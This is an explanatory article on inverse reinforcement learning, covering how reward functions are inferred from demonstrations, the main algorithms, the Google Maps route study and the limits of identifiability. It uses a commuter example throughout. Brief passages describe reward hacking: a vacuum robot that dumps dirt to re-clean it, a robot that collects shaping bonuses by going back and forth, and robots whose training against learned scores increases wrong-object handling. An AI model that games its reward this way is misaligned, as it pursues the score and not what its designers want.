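# Learning reward functions from demonstrations: what a recovered cost function reveals about an expert's values

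## What does it mean to recover a reward from behaviour, and why do it?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. The input is behaviour, such as a driver's routes, a pilot's stick movements or a bee's visits to flowers. The output is a reward function, which gives each step a number, with higher numbers for steps that serve the aim better. Engineers often prefer a cost function, which is a reward function with the sign reversed, so it is minimised rather than maximised. The field calls whoever supplies the behaviour the expert, even if they aren't skilled. Control engineers know the problem as inverse optimal control, and economists do much the same thing under the name structural estimation. Both groups started well before machine learning researchers did.

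### A commute as a decision problem

A commuter drives to work each morning, either by the motorway or by a road along the river. The motorway takes 20 minutes when it is clear and 50 when it is jammed, and it jams one day in five. The river road always takes 30 minutes. The commuter cannot see from home whether the motorway is jammed.

Economics and machine learning both describe such a situation as a Markov decision process. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of both literatures, sets out its parts. A state is everything about the present that affects what happens next. In this example, the states are being at home, on a clear motorway, on a jammed one, on the river road and at work. An action is something the commuter can do in a state. The environment consists of the states, the actions and the probabilities with which actions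 lead from one state to the next. The action "take the motorway" leads from home to a clear motorway with probability 0.8 and to a jam with probability 0.2. Only the reward function $R(s,a)$, which gives the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, specifies what is good or bad.

A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always take the river road" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin to choose the road". A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run through the environment, such as home, take the motorway, jam, sit it out, work. A demonstration is a trajectory that the expert produces.

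Rewards often arrive late, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 fixes how much the delay matters. Each step of waiting multiplies a reward by $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. The value of a policy from a given state is then the total discounted reward that it earns on average:

$$V_\pi(s) = E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s\right]$$

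Suppose the commuter's cost is minutes on the road, and $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that discounting over half an hour makes no difference. The river road has a value of −30. The motorway has a value of 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−50) = −26, so it is the better choice.

That was the forward problem: given the environment and the reward, find the policy with the highest value. In larger cases nobody can compare whole policies one by one, and the standard tool is Bellman's equation, which breaks the comparison into single steps:

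$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

The best achievable value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. Reinforcement learning methods solve this equation approximately, by trial and error.

In the inverse problem, we know the environment and the commuter's trajectories and want to find the reward. Suppose the commuter took the river road every morning for a year. To infer a reward from that record, we need an assumption about which policy an expert with a given reward would follow. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls this assumption the behavioural model. The simplest one is that the expert always takes the action with the highest value. On that assumption, the commuter's cost cannot be minutes alone, because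 then the commuter would have taken the motorway. Perhaps arriving more than 40 minutes after setting out carries a penalty equivalent to $L$ extra minutes. The motorway then costs 26 + 0.2$L$ on average, and the river road is the better choice if $L$ is more than 20. We have then learned something about the commuter's priorities that the commuter never stated, but it is only a lower bound on $L$, and a fondness for the river view worth more than 4 minutes a trip would explain the record equally well.

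### Where the question came from

Kalaba and Bellman (1963) asked in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control* which criterion functions lead to a given optimal policy. Kalman (1964) answered the question fully for one class of systems in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* Kalman started with a controller, such as one that holds an aircraft level, and looked for every cost under which it would be optimal. The analysis is limited to quadratic costs and to linear systems with constant coefficients, a single control and state variables that can all be measured. Under these conditions, a stable controller is optimal for some cost exactly when a quantity called the return difference is at least one in absolute value at all frequencies. Roughly, this means the feedback must never amplify the effect of variations in the system's own components.

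Some controllers fail this test, so not all behaviour has a cost of the permitted kind behind it. The limits on permitted costs matter because, as Obermayer and Muckler (1965) pointed out in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, even an unstable system is "optimal" if one may choose any loss function. In the same report, written for NASA, they also asked by what criterion a human operator's control might be optimal. They computed candidate criteria from existing mathematical models of human operators. The data were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the idea that operators optimise.

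In a better-known case from economics, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to give each bus a new or rebuilt engine. Replacing an engine early meant spending money too soon, while waiting risked breakdowns that would annoy passengers. Rust used ten years of monthly mileage and replacement records for 104 buses to infer the costs that would make Zurcher's decisions optimal, including the cost of lost goodwill, which doesn't appear in any ledger. In a footnote, Rust calls this solving the "inverse" problem.

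In Rust's data, each engine replacement cost about 25 per cent more for a newer group of buses than for an older group, yet Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines some 57,600 miles sooner. If Zurcher knew what he was doing, the newer buses' running costs must have been climbing faster. Rust thought it reasonable to assume he did, since Zurcher had over 20 years' experience and a job to keep. But Rust had no records of breakdowns, so he could not separate the cost of ordinary upkeep from the cost of failures.

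Machine learning was the last field to take up the problem. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, asked how to determine the reward an agent is optimising from measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs, together with a model of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for choosing among them. Two require the complete policy, while the third needs only a finite set of observed trajectories, which is all that anyone has in practice. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the idea to teach a machine a task by demonstration. Economists and machine learning researchers had worked independently, but according to Rawat and Rust (the same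 John Rust) their models have since converged on very similar mathematics.

### The case for a reward over a copy

Copying an expert is easier than recovering the expert's reward. Imitation learning, in its plainest form, fits a policy directly to recorded pairs of states and actions, like any prediction rule fitted to labelled examples. It uses no reward and, as Rawat and Rust note, does not assume that the actions were good. So anyone who wants to recover a reward has to show what the extra step adds. The usual argument for it has several premises, and I would not give them equal weight.

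The best supported reason is that people struggle to write down what they want from a machine. Obermayer and Muckler described how control engineers in the 1960s tried one performance index after another until the resulting system looked good. The real criterion was the engineer's judgement, and the formula was adjusted to fit it. A standard textbook example is a vacuum robot that earns a reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up, and whose best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again. Developers of language models have the same difficulty, and rely partly on example answers that people have written.

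People can often demonstrate a task even when they cannot specify its reward. Abbeel and Ng give the example of driving. People can drive, but few could say how they trade off their aims on the road. Learning a reward from demonstrations works only for tasks that somebody can perform, and it still requires some specification. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so an engineer has to list what might matter, and the demonstrations supply the weights. If a driver values a view of the river but no listed feature captures it, the method cannot recover that preference.

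Another reason to recover a reward is that it is supposed to be shorter than a policy and to carry over to new situations. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) rightly list this as a presupposition of the method. In a city with 10,000 junctions, a table of directions to one workplace has 10,000 entries, and a new job needs a new table. A cost made up of minutes, tolls and lateness has three weights and works for any destination. But real rewards can be far larger. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, by Barnes and colleagues at Google Maps, estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips. Although the resulting function has 360 million parameters, it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent worldwide.

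A recovered reward can carry over to new situations, which matters more than its brevity. If the river road closes, a copy of the commuter's habits gives no guidance, but a cost still ranks the remaining routes. Copying can fail even when the environment stays the same, because a small error takes the machine into a state the expert never visited, where it has no example to follow. Economists make the same case for recovering preferences instead of summarising past choices. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied too little for past data to show directly what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues, whose work Rawat and Rust describe, estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed how the same people would behave under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most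 Danes better off, raise total revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. This forecast is for a tax regime outside the data, and it is only as good as the recovered preferences. Where past conditions have varied enough, a plain summary of behaviour can also support some predictions, with fewer assumptions.

A reward can also be inspected. One can show the commuter a lateness penalty of 25 minutes and ask whether it seems right, which is harder to do with a table of turnings. This is an advantage when the reward has three weights, but if it has 360 million parameters, somebody would have to build tools for reading it before inspection could help much.

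Finally, a machine with the expert's reward might do better than the expert. A perfect copy repeats the expert's mistakes, whereas a machine that pursues the same goal with more computing power or newer traffic data can find routes the commuter missed. In chess, programs surpassed the best human players by playing against themselves with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, but nobody had to infer that reward. A method that learns the reward from demonstrations must first recognise which of the expert's choices were mistakes. If the commuter wrongly believes that the motorway jams every other day, the river road will seem faster on average (30 minutes against 35). An observer who assumes the commuter knows the true odds of a jam will attribute the choice of the river road to a strong aversion to being late. I therefore think outperforming the expert is the weakest of these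 reasons for recovering a reward, at least as a general promise.

### Two uses of a recovered reward

Abbeel and Ng showed that their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. The inferred reward is a means of finding this policy, so if the policy works, it does not matter whether the expert cared about the things the inferred reward contains.

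How much it matters that a recovered reward matches the expert's true intentions depends on its purpose. Skalse distinguishes using IRL for imitation from using it to understand what the expert wants. For imitation, the inferred preferences need not match the expert's intentions, as long as they help the machine imitate. For understanding, they do need to match, and Skalse's thesis is mainly about this second case. The match also matters for an assistant that acts on someone's behalf in one new task after another. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study such an assistant, which receives a new demonstration whenever it surprises the human by acting suboptimally, and they measure success by how few surprises there are.

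The commuter's two possible motives show the difference. To drive the commuter to work by the river road, a machine can use either the lateness penalty or the fondness for the view, since both lead to the same route. Now suppose the river road closes and a railway opens, which takes 28 minutes every day, all of it in a tunnel. A commuter who dreads being late should take the train, because the motorway takes 26 minutes, and adding a fifth of the lateness penalty, which exceeds 20 minutes, brings the total above 30. A commuter who only liked the river gets no view on either route, and should take the motorway to save two minutes.

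## How is a reward computed from demonstrations?

Besides a behavioural model, an IRL algorithm needs a rule for choosing one reward, because many rewards can fit the same demonstrations. For example, the lateness penalty and the fondness for the river both fit the same ones.

### Three models of how experts choose

Behavioural models need a value for each action as well as for each state. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward that the expert earns on average by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing optimally ever after. Subtracting $V^*(s)$, the best achievable value of the state, gives the optimal advantage:

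$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one. If the commuter's cost function counts only minutes, the motorway has an advantage of 0 and the river road an advantage of −4.

Most current IRL algorithms, according to Skalse, assume one of three models. Under optimal choice, the model behind the commuter example so far, the expert only takes actions whose advantage is zero. People make mistakes, though, and under this model a single odd morning rules out a reward completely. A Boltzmann-rational expert may take any action, but takes better ones more often:

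$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\beta A^*(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta A^*(s,a'))}$$

This formula is called the softmax. At $\beta = 0$ the expert chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the expert's choices become closer to optimal. A commuter who cares only about minutes takes the river road on 40 per cent of mornings if $\beta$ is 0.1 per minute, and on 12 per cent if it is 0.5.

The inferred lateness penalty $L$ depends on how we model the expert. Suppose the commuter takes the river road on six mornings in ten. An optimal expert would use both roads only if they were equally good, so $L$ must be 20 minutes. A Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta = 0.1$ must prefer the river road by about 4 minutes, which makes $L$ about 40 minutes. With $\beta = 0.2$, $L$ is about 30 minutes. The Boltzmann model gives an estimate of $L$ where the optimal model often gives only a bound, but the estimate depends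 on the $\beta$ that the analyst supplies.

The third model is maximum causal entropy (MCE). Here the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping choices random:

$$E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(R(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\right]$$

The entropy $H$ is largest when all actions are equally probable, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy is again a softmax, now of $Q_\alpha(s,a)/\alpha$, where $Q_\alpha$ solves the soft Bellman equation:

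$$Q_\alpha(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\; \alpha \log \sum_{a'} \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_\alpha(s',a')}{\alpha}\right)$$

The only change from Bellman's equation is that a smooth log-sum replaces the maximum over next actions. A Boltzmann-rational expert chooses noisily but values each action as if every later choice will be perfect, whereas an MCE expert's values also allow for noise in later choices. In Skalse's example, a traveller chooses between a direct train and a route with several changes that is slightly faster if they catch every connection. Someone prone to mistakes may sensibly take the direct train, and the MCE model roughly captures this.

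The two noisy models also differ when routes branch. Suppose two roads to work lead on from the north bridge and one from the south bridge, and all three trips take equally long. Under the Boltzmann model, each bridge gets half the trips, so the southern route gets twice as many as either northern one. Rawat and Rust list this as a defect, known as label bias. Under MCE, each route gets a third of the trips. This split is less plausible if the two northern roads merely pass on either side of the same square, because few drivers would count them as separate options.

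Economists derive the softmax from a different model, in which the expert always takes the best action, but the reward of each action includes a preference shock that the expert sees and the observer does not. For example, the commuter may have a parcel to drop off by the river one morning. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, then the probability that an action is best is exactly a softmax, and the values obey the soft Bellman equation. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the shock model and the MCE model give every trajectory the same probability when their scales match, so no amount of recorded behaviour can distinguish them.

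Economists explain the randomness by assuming that each river-road morning was the right choice for reasons nobody else could see. It could instead be noise or a taste for variety, though Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should value randomness for its own sake. The difference matters for a machine that acts for the commuter, because steering the car back to the motorway would correct a slip but spoil the errand with the parcel. People probably fit none of the three models exactly, and a poor fit can distort the inferred reward.

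### Guess, solve, compare, adjust

Whichever model they assume, most IRL methods run the same loop. They guess a reward, solve for the behaviour that it would produce, compare this behaviour with the demonstrations, and adjust the guess. For the commuter who takes the motorway on 40 per cent of mornings, with a cost of one per minute, $\beta = 0.1$ and only $L$ unknown, the loop might go like this:

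| Guess for $L$ (minutes) | Predicted motorway mornings | Predicted late arrivals per 100 mornings | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 12 | The commuter is late 8 times, so raise $L$ |
| 20 | 50% | 10 | Still too many, so raise $L$ |
| 40 | 40% | 8 | Match, so stop |

Solving for behaviour usually takes the most computation, because each new guess at the reward requires solving a complete forward problem. The methods differ in how they solve it, what they compare, and which reward they choose when several match. All of them normally work through the whole set of demonstrations many times, rather than updating once after each new one.

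### Margins and matched features

As Rawat and Rust describe it, Ng and Russell's early rule was to choose the reward function that makes the expert's total reward exceed that of any alternative policy by the widest margin. The reward function's weights need a limit, since otherwise doubling them would double the margin.

The reward with the widest margin is not necessarily the most plausible. For the commuter who always drives by the river, suppose the penalties for each minute and each late arrival must lie between −1 and 1. The river road takes 4 minutes longer on average and avoids 0.2 late arrivals. The margin is widest when the penalty is 1 for a late arrival and −1 for a minute, which would mean that the commuter enjoys a longer drive. If we rule out negative penalties, the penalty for a minute becomes zero. Both answers make the river road the best choice, but most people wouldn't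 guess either one about a commuter.

A margin rule contains a hidden assumption about which rewards are likely. Ramachandran and Amir made this assumption explicit in 2007 with Bayesian IRL, which starts from a prior probability for each reward and uses the Boltzmann model to update it on the demonstrations. The result is a probability distribution over rewards, so the method need not choose one. They showed that Ng and Russell's margin algorithm picks the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards with few non-zero entries, which amounts to assuming that experts care about few things.

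Abbeel and Ng also used margins, but made the choice of reward matter less. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The value of a policy is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the policy's feature counts, the expected discounted total of each feature. Two policies with the same feature counts have the same value whatever $w$ is, so the learner can do as well as the expert by matching the expert's counts, without recovering the expert's reward.

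Their algorithm keeps a list of policies. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, solves for the best policy under those weights, and adds that policy to the list. It stops when the margin is small, because some mixture of the listed policies then nearly matches the expert. Our commuter averages 28.4 minutes and 0.08 late arrivals a morning, and a machine matches both by taking the motorway on 40 per cent of mornings, chosen at random. The match guarantees good imitation, but it gives no particular reason to think that the last weights tried are the commuter's.

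Margin methods also assume that the demonstrations score clearly better than the alternatives under a single reward. Ziebart and colleagues objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and that the features always omit something the expert cared about.

### Maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues' own rule, from 2008, became the standard one. Many distributions over trajectories match the expert's feature counts, and they chose the one with the highest entropy, which adds the least structure beyond the match. In an environment without chance, each trajectory $\tau$ then has a probability that falls exponentially with its total cost:

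$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp(-c_\theta(\tau)), \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(-c_\theta(\tau'))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the cost, such as the price of a minute and the price of arriving late. The normalising sum $Z$ runs over every possible trajectory and makes the probabilities add up to one. The method picks the $\theta$ under which the $N$ demonstrations are most probable, or equivalently the one that minimises

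$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_\theta(\tau_i) + \log Z$$

Making the demonstrated trajectories cheaper lowers the first term. But $\log Z$ rises when any trajectory becomes cheaper, so making everything cheap gains nothing, and the demonstrated trajectories have to become cheap relative to the alternatives. The derivative of $\log Z$ is minus the average of $\nabla_\theta c_\theta$ over the model's own trajectories, which gives

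$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta c_\theta(\tau_i) - E_{\tau \sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta c_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

If the cost is a weighted sum of features, the gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the model's. When the model produces more late arrivals than the expert, the algorithm raises the weight on lateness, as in the table above. At the minimum the counts match, so the method keeps Abbeel and Ng's guarantee. It also selects a single reward, provided that the features are not redundant.

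If an expert is perfectly consistent, the estimate grows without limit. For example, if the commuter never takes the motorway, every increase in $L$ makes the record slightly more probable. To prevent this, practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights, which is another assumption about what experts are like.

Chance in the environment is a further complication. Suppose we weight each of the commuter's trajectories by its probability in the environment times $\exp(-\text{cost})$, at a cost of 0.1 per minute. A clear run has such a low cost compared with a jam that the model predicts jams on about one motorway trip in 80, although they occur on one in five. The model works as if the commuter could choose to have good luck, which Rawat and Rust call a risk-seeking bias. Ziebart and colleagues removed this bias in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the expert's choices, which produced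 the MCE model. Their algorithm solves the soft Bellman equation backwards from the end of the task, then works forwards to find how often the resulting policy visits each state, and then adjusts the weights.

Luck can still affect the estimate through the data. Suppose that in 250 mornings the commuter takes the motorway 100 times and meets 15 jams instead of the expected 20. Fitting only the choices, by maximum likelihood, gives an $L$ of about 40, as before. Matching the recorded late arrivals gives about 62, because the commuter's good luck is mistaken for caution. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the two approaches agree when data are unlimited, and that with limited data they agree if the environment involves no chance. Matching is easier to compute because its optimisation problem is convex, with no false minima where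 an algorithm can get stuck, whereas the likelihood problem is not convex in general.

They also show that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, the squared error in the weights is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations roughly halve the typical error. This guarantee is stronger than earlier ones. However, their measure of error counts a mistake only to the extent that it changes behaviour, so two rewards that lead to identical behaviour count as equally correct even if they describe very different motives.

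### Sampling the sum, or training a classifier

For a robot arm with seven joints, nobody can add up $Z$ over all possible movements, and often nobody has an exact model of the environment either. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, estimated the sum from $M$ sampled movements:

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(-c_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}$$

Here $q(\tau)$ is the probability that the sampling policy produces a movement, and dividing by it corrects for the policy producing some movements more often than others. Low-cost movements make up most of the sum, so a sampler that rarely produces them gives a poor estimate. The method therefore improves the sampler in rounds. The robot tries some movements, the algorithm updates the cost using all the samples so far, and then it improves the policy a little against the new cost. This avoids fully solving the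 forward problem for each guess at the cost.

The cost was a neural network, so nobody had to list features by hand. Finn and colleagues constrained this flexible cost by penalising sudden changes in it and any demonstration along which it did not fall steadily. They tested the method on a real robot, giving 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task by guiding its arm. When they had tried writing a cost by hand, the robot cracked a plate. With the learned cost, it placed a plate in a dish rack in every trial, whereas an earlier sampling method failed every time.

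The second task, pouring almonds into a cup, shows more about the recovered cost. The policy the robot learned alongside the cost succeeded in 84.7 per cent of trials. When Finn and colleagues kept the learned cost and trained a fresh policy on it for new cup positions, success fell to 34 per cent. The cost explained behaviour only near the movements already seen, and they noted that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. That is fine for pouring almonds, but it leaves no cost to use in new situations.

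Adversarial methods avoid computing $Z$ by training a classifier. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, the classifier is trained to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's, and the learner is rewarded for steps that the classifier labels as the expert's. Once the learner copies the expert perfectly, the classifier's best output is 0.5 for every step, so it can no longer serve as a reward function.

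Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by fixing the form of the classifier. Its probability that a step came from the expert is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp(f(s,a))}{\exp(f(s,a)) + \pi(a|s)}$$

where $\pi$ is the learner's current policy, whose probabilities are known, and only $f$ has to be learned. The learner's reward is the log-odds, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a|s)$. On average the second part is the entropy of the policy, so the learner is solving the MCE problem with $f$ as its reward. Training alternates between the classifier and the policy, and needs only samples from the environment.

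With no further restriction, $f$ ends up equal to the logarithm of the expert's policy. For the commuter that is −0.51 for the river road and −0.92 for the motorway, which only restates the 60 and 40 per cent. To get at the reward behind the habit, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The function $g$ is the candidate reward, while $h$ absorbs credit that only moves between earlier and later steps. This candidate provably equals the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the connections between states meet a technical condition. The commuter's random traffic jams violate the first condition. In one test recounted by Rawat and Rust, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs after training. The reward from plain adversarial imitation was useless to it, but with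 $g$ it learned a new way to crawl.

### What the Google Maps study measured

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) studied route preferences, a problem much like the commuter's. They learned a reward from 110 million trips and tested it on 10 million later ones, all from a two-week period. Their algorithm assumes that travellers choose noisily for the first $H$ steps and then follow the best route. It reduces to a margin method when $H = 0$, to Bayesian IRL when $H = 1$ and to maximum entropy IRL when $H$ is unlimited. $H = 10$ worked best, perhaps because people weigh up nearby roads and approximate the rest.

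The reported gain of 16 to 24 per cent in route quality is a relative gain in accuracy, the share of test trips where the recommended route matches every segment of the route actually taken. The baseline is the fastest route adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, accuracy rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of 16 per cent but an absolute one of under 7 percentage points. A measure of overlap between the recommended and actual routes rose less, from 69 to 72 per cent. The 24 per cent gain is for mopeds and scooters in nine test cities. The abstract describes the whole range as global, but Barnes and colleagues had no worldwide data for two-wheelers.

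Most of the 360 million parameters are adjustable weights, one for each road segment, and these weights improved accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did. In the nine cities, a driving reward built only from general features such as travel time and road type reached about 45 or 46 per cent accuracy with any of the noisy behavioural models. Adding the segment weights raised all of these models to about 50 per cent, within half a point of one another, while the margin method reached 47 per cent.

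Some of the segment weights correct errors in the map and don't reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the algorithm learned a large reward for driving through the gate, which improved the directions.

Matching past routes is also an indirect test of preferences. All the trips come from people using navigation, so many drivers presumably saw a suggested route, and a match may partly reflect drivers following those earlier suggestions. The accuracy figures do not measure whether travellers arrived sooner or liked the new routes better. Barnes and colleagues accept that their method learns some rewards that do not reflect what users want, even after the data is cleaned. The study is strong evidence that IRL can predict routes at very large scale, but much weaker evidence that it recovers why people choose them.

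### Robotics in 2026

Robotics has largely moved to a different way of obtaining rewards. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists IRL among the approaches that gave each task its own reward before foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of text, images or video. Researchers now build one evaluator for many tasks. It takes an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and camera images of the robot, and returns a score. The survey covers 114 such methods.

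Demonstrations still supply much of the training data, but the instruction states the goal, so nobody has to infer it from behaviour. The evaluator only has to judge whether the robot is achieving that goal. Many evaluators learn to judge this from the order of frames in successful demonstrations, on the assumption that later frames show more progress. Finn and colleagues relied on the same idea when they penalised costs that failed to fall along a demonstration.

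That assumption fails when a robot drops what it has picked up, or carries the wrong object smoothly to the end. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, including videos of such failures. Final scores from the best evaluators ranked whole attempts well enough to select good ones or filter out bad ones. Scores given during an attempt tracked how far along the attempt was more closely than whether the state of the task had improved. None of the evaluators indicated when the camera view needed to judge the attempt was missing. These faults matter most when a robot trains against the score, because training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, optimising a policy against a fixed learned reward increased both successes and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object.

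## How many rewards explain the same behaviour?

Infinitely many rewards can explain the same behaviour. Even unlimited data can only narrow the expert's reward down to a set of candidates, so the reward is called partially identifiable. The lateness penalty and the fondness for the river view are both in that set. For each of the three standard behavioural models, researchers now know exactly which rewards the set contains, assuming that the observer knows the environment and the discount factor and that the expert chooses as the model says.

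### Constant rewards and changes of unit

Suppose the commuter cares about nothing, so that every step has a reward of zero. Every policy is then optimal, including always taking the river road, so the zero reward explains any record at all. So does any other constant reward, provided that the commuter goes on receiving it for ever. (If it stopped on arrival at work, a positive constant would favour routes with more steps.)

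Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no series of experiments can rule out a constant reward for an expert assumed to be optimal. An indifferent expert may happen to behave just like one with preferences, so an algorithm that always recognised indifference would misread some experts who do have preferences. Their definition of successful identification therefore makes an exception for indifferent experts.

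They also prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant in every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states represent the same preferences as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh rightly regard this ambiguity as superficial, because a convention such as "the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1" removes it. The harder cases are rewards that differ in substance but produce the same behaviour in the observed environment.

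Units cause more trouble when the expert is noisy, because the data depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the advantage. This is why the estimate of the lateness penalty changed with the assumed $\beta$. The commuter's 4-minute preference for the river road at a $\beta$ of 0.1 could equally be a 40-minute preference at 0.01, since a strong preference followed erratically gives the same choice probabilities as a weak one followed consistently. The same problem arises in the economists' version, where Rawat and Rust divide value by the scale of the preference shocks. An observer who knows either the strength of the preference or the consistency of choice can work out the other, but cannot infer both from one record of choices.

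### Moving credit between steps

A less obvious ambiguity came out of a practical problem. Engineers who train a robot by trial and error often add small extra rewards as hints, so that it learns faster, and some hints backfire. If a robot earns a bonus for each step towards its goal and loses nothing for stepping away, it can collect bonuses for ever by going back and forth. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which hints are safe. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

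$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state that the step leads to. This change is called potential shaping. The robot no longer gains extra reward by going back and forth, because it loses on the way down whatever it gained on the way up.

To see why behaviour stays the same, add up the extra rewards over the first three steps of a trajectory, discounting each step as usual:

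$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so after $n$ steps the sum telescopes to $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first term goes to zero as $n$ grows, and if the trajectory ends in a terminal state, the potential there is zero by definition. Every trajectory from $s_0$ therefore loses exactly $\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the expert does.

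Potential shaping lowers both $Q^*(s,a)$ and $V^*(s)$ by $\Phi(s)$, so the advantage does not change. Optimal and Boltzmann-rational experts choose by the advantage alone, so their behaviour does not change either. The behaviour of a maximum causal entropy (MCE) expert is also unchanged, because its soft Q-values fall by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in the state, and a softmax gives the same output when all its inputs shift by the same amount.

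Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that apart from rescaling, any other addition to the reward can change the optimal policy in some environment. If an observer is interested in only one known environment, more changes to the reward leave the optimal policy the same.

### A café on the way to work

Suppose a commuter can walk from Home straight to Work for a reward of 2, or walk to a Café for a reward of 0 and then to Work for a reward of 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the café route is worth 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is 0.7 more than the direct route.

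If we set $\Phi(\text{Café}) = 3$ and leave the potentials of Home and Work at zero, the reward for the step from Home to the Café rises by 0.9 × 3 to 2.7. The reward for the step from the Café to Work falls by 3 to 0. The direct route still earns 2 and the café route still earns 2.7.

| Step | Original reward | After shaping, with $\Phi(\text{Café}) = 3$ | Logarithm of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
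| Home to Work | 2 | 2 | −1.10 |
| Home to Café | 0 | 2.7 | −0.40 |
| Café to Work | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lead of the café route | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An optimal commuter takes the café route under either of the first two rewards. A Boltzmann-rational commuter with $\beta = 1$ takes it with probability

$$\frac{e^{2.7}}{e^{2.7} + e^{2}} = 0.668$$

under both, so two people with these rewards would leave indistinguishable records. Yet the original reward prizes arriving at work, and prizes it more for someone who comes by way of the café. The shaped reward prizes the café, and getting from there to work is worth nothing. Anyone who wanted to know what the commuter cares about would get opposite answers from them.

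Other potentials imply stranger preferences. If $\Phi(\text{Café})$ is 10, the commuter loves going to the café (a reward of 9) and hates the walk on to work (−7). If it is −10, the commuter hates going to the café (−9) and loves leaving it (13). Raising the potential of Home to 3 in the original example lowers the reward of both first steps by 3, so the direct route is worth −1 and the café route −0.3. We therefore cannot tell from the record whether the commuter likes going to work at all, only that going by the café is better by 0.7. That difference is enough to predict the commuter's mornings until the environment changes.

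### The logarithm of the policy fits too

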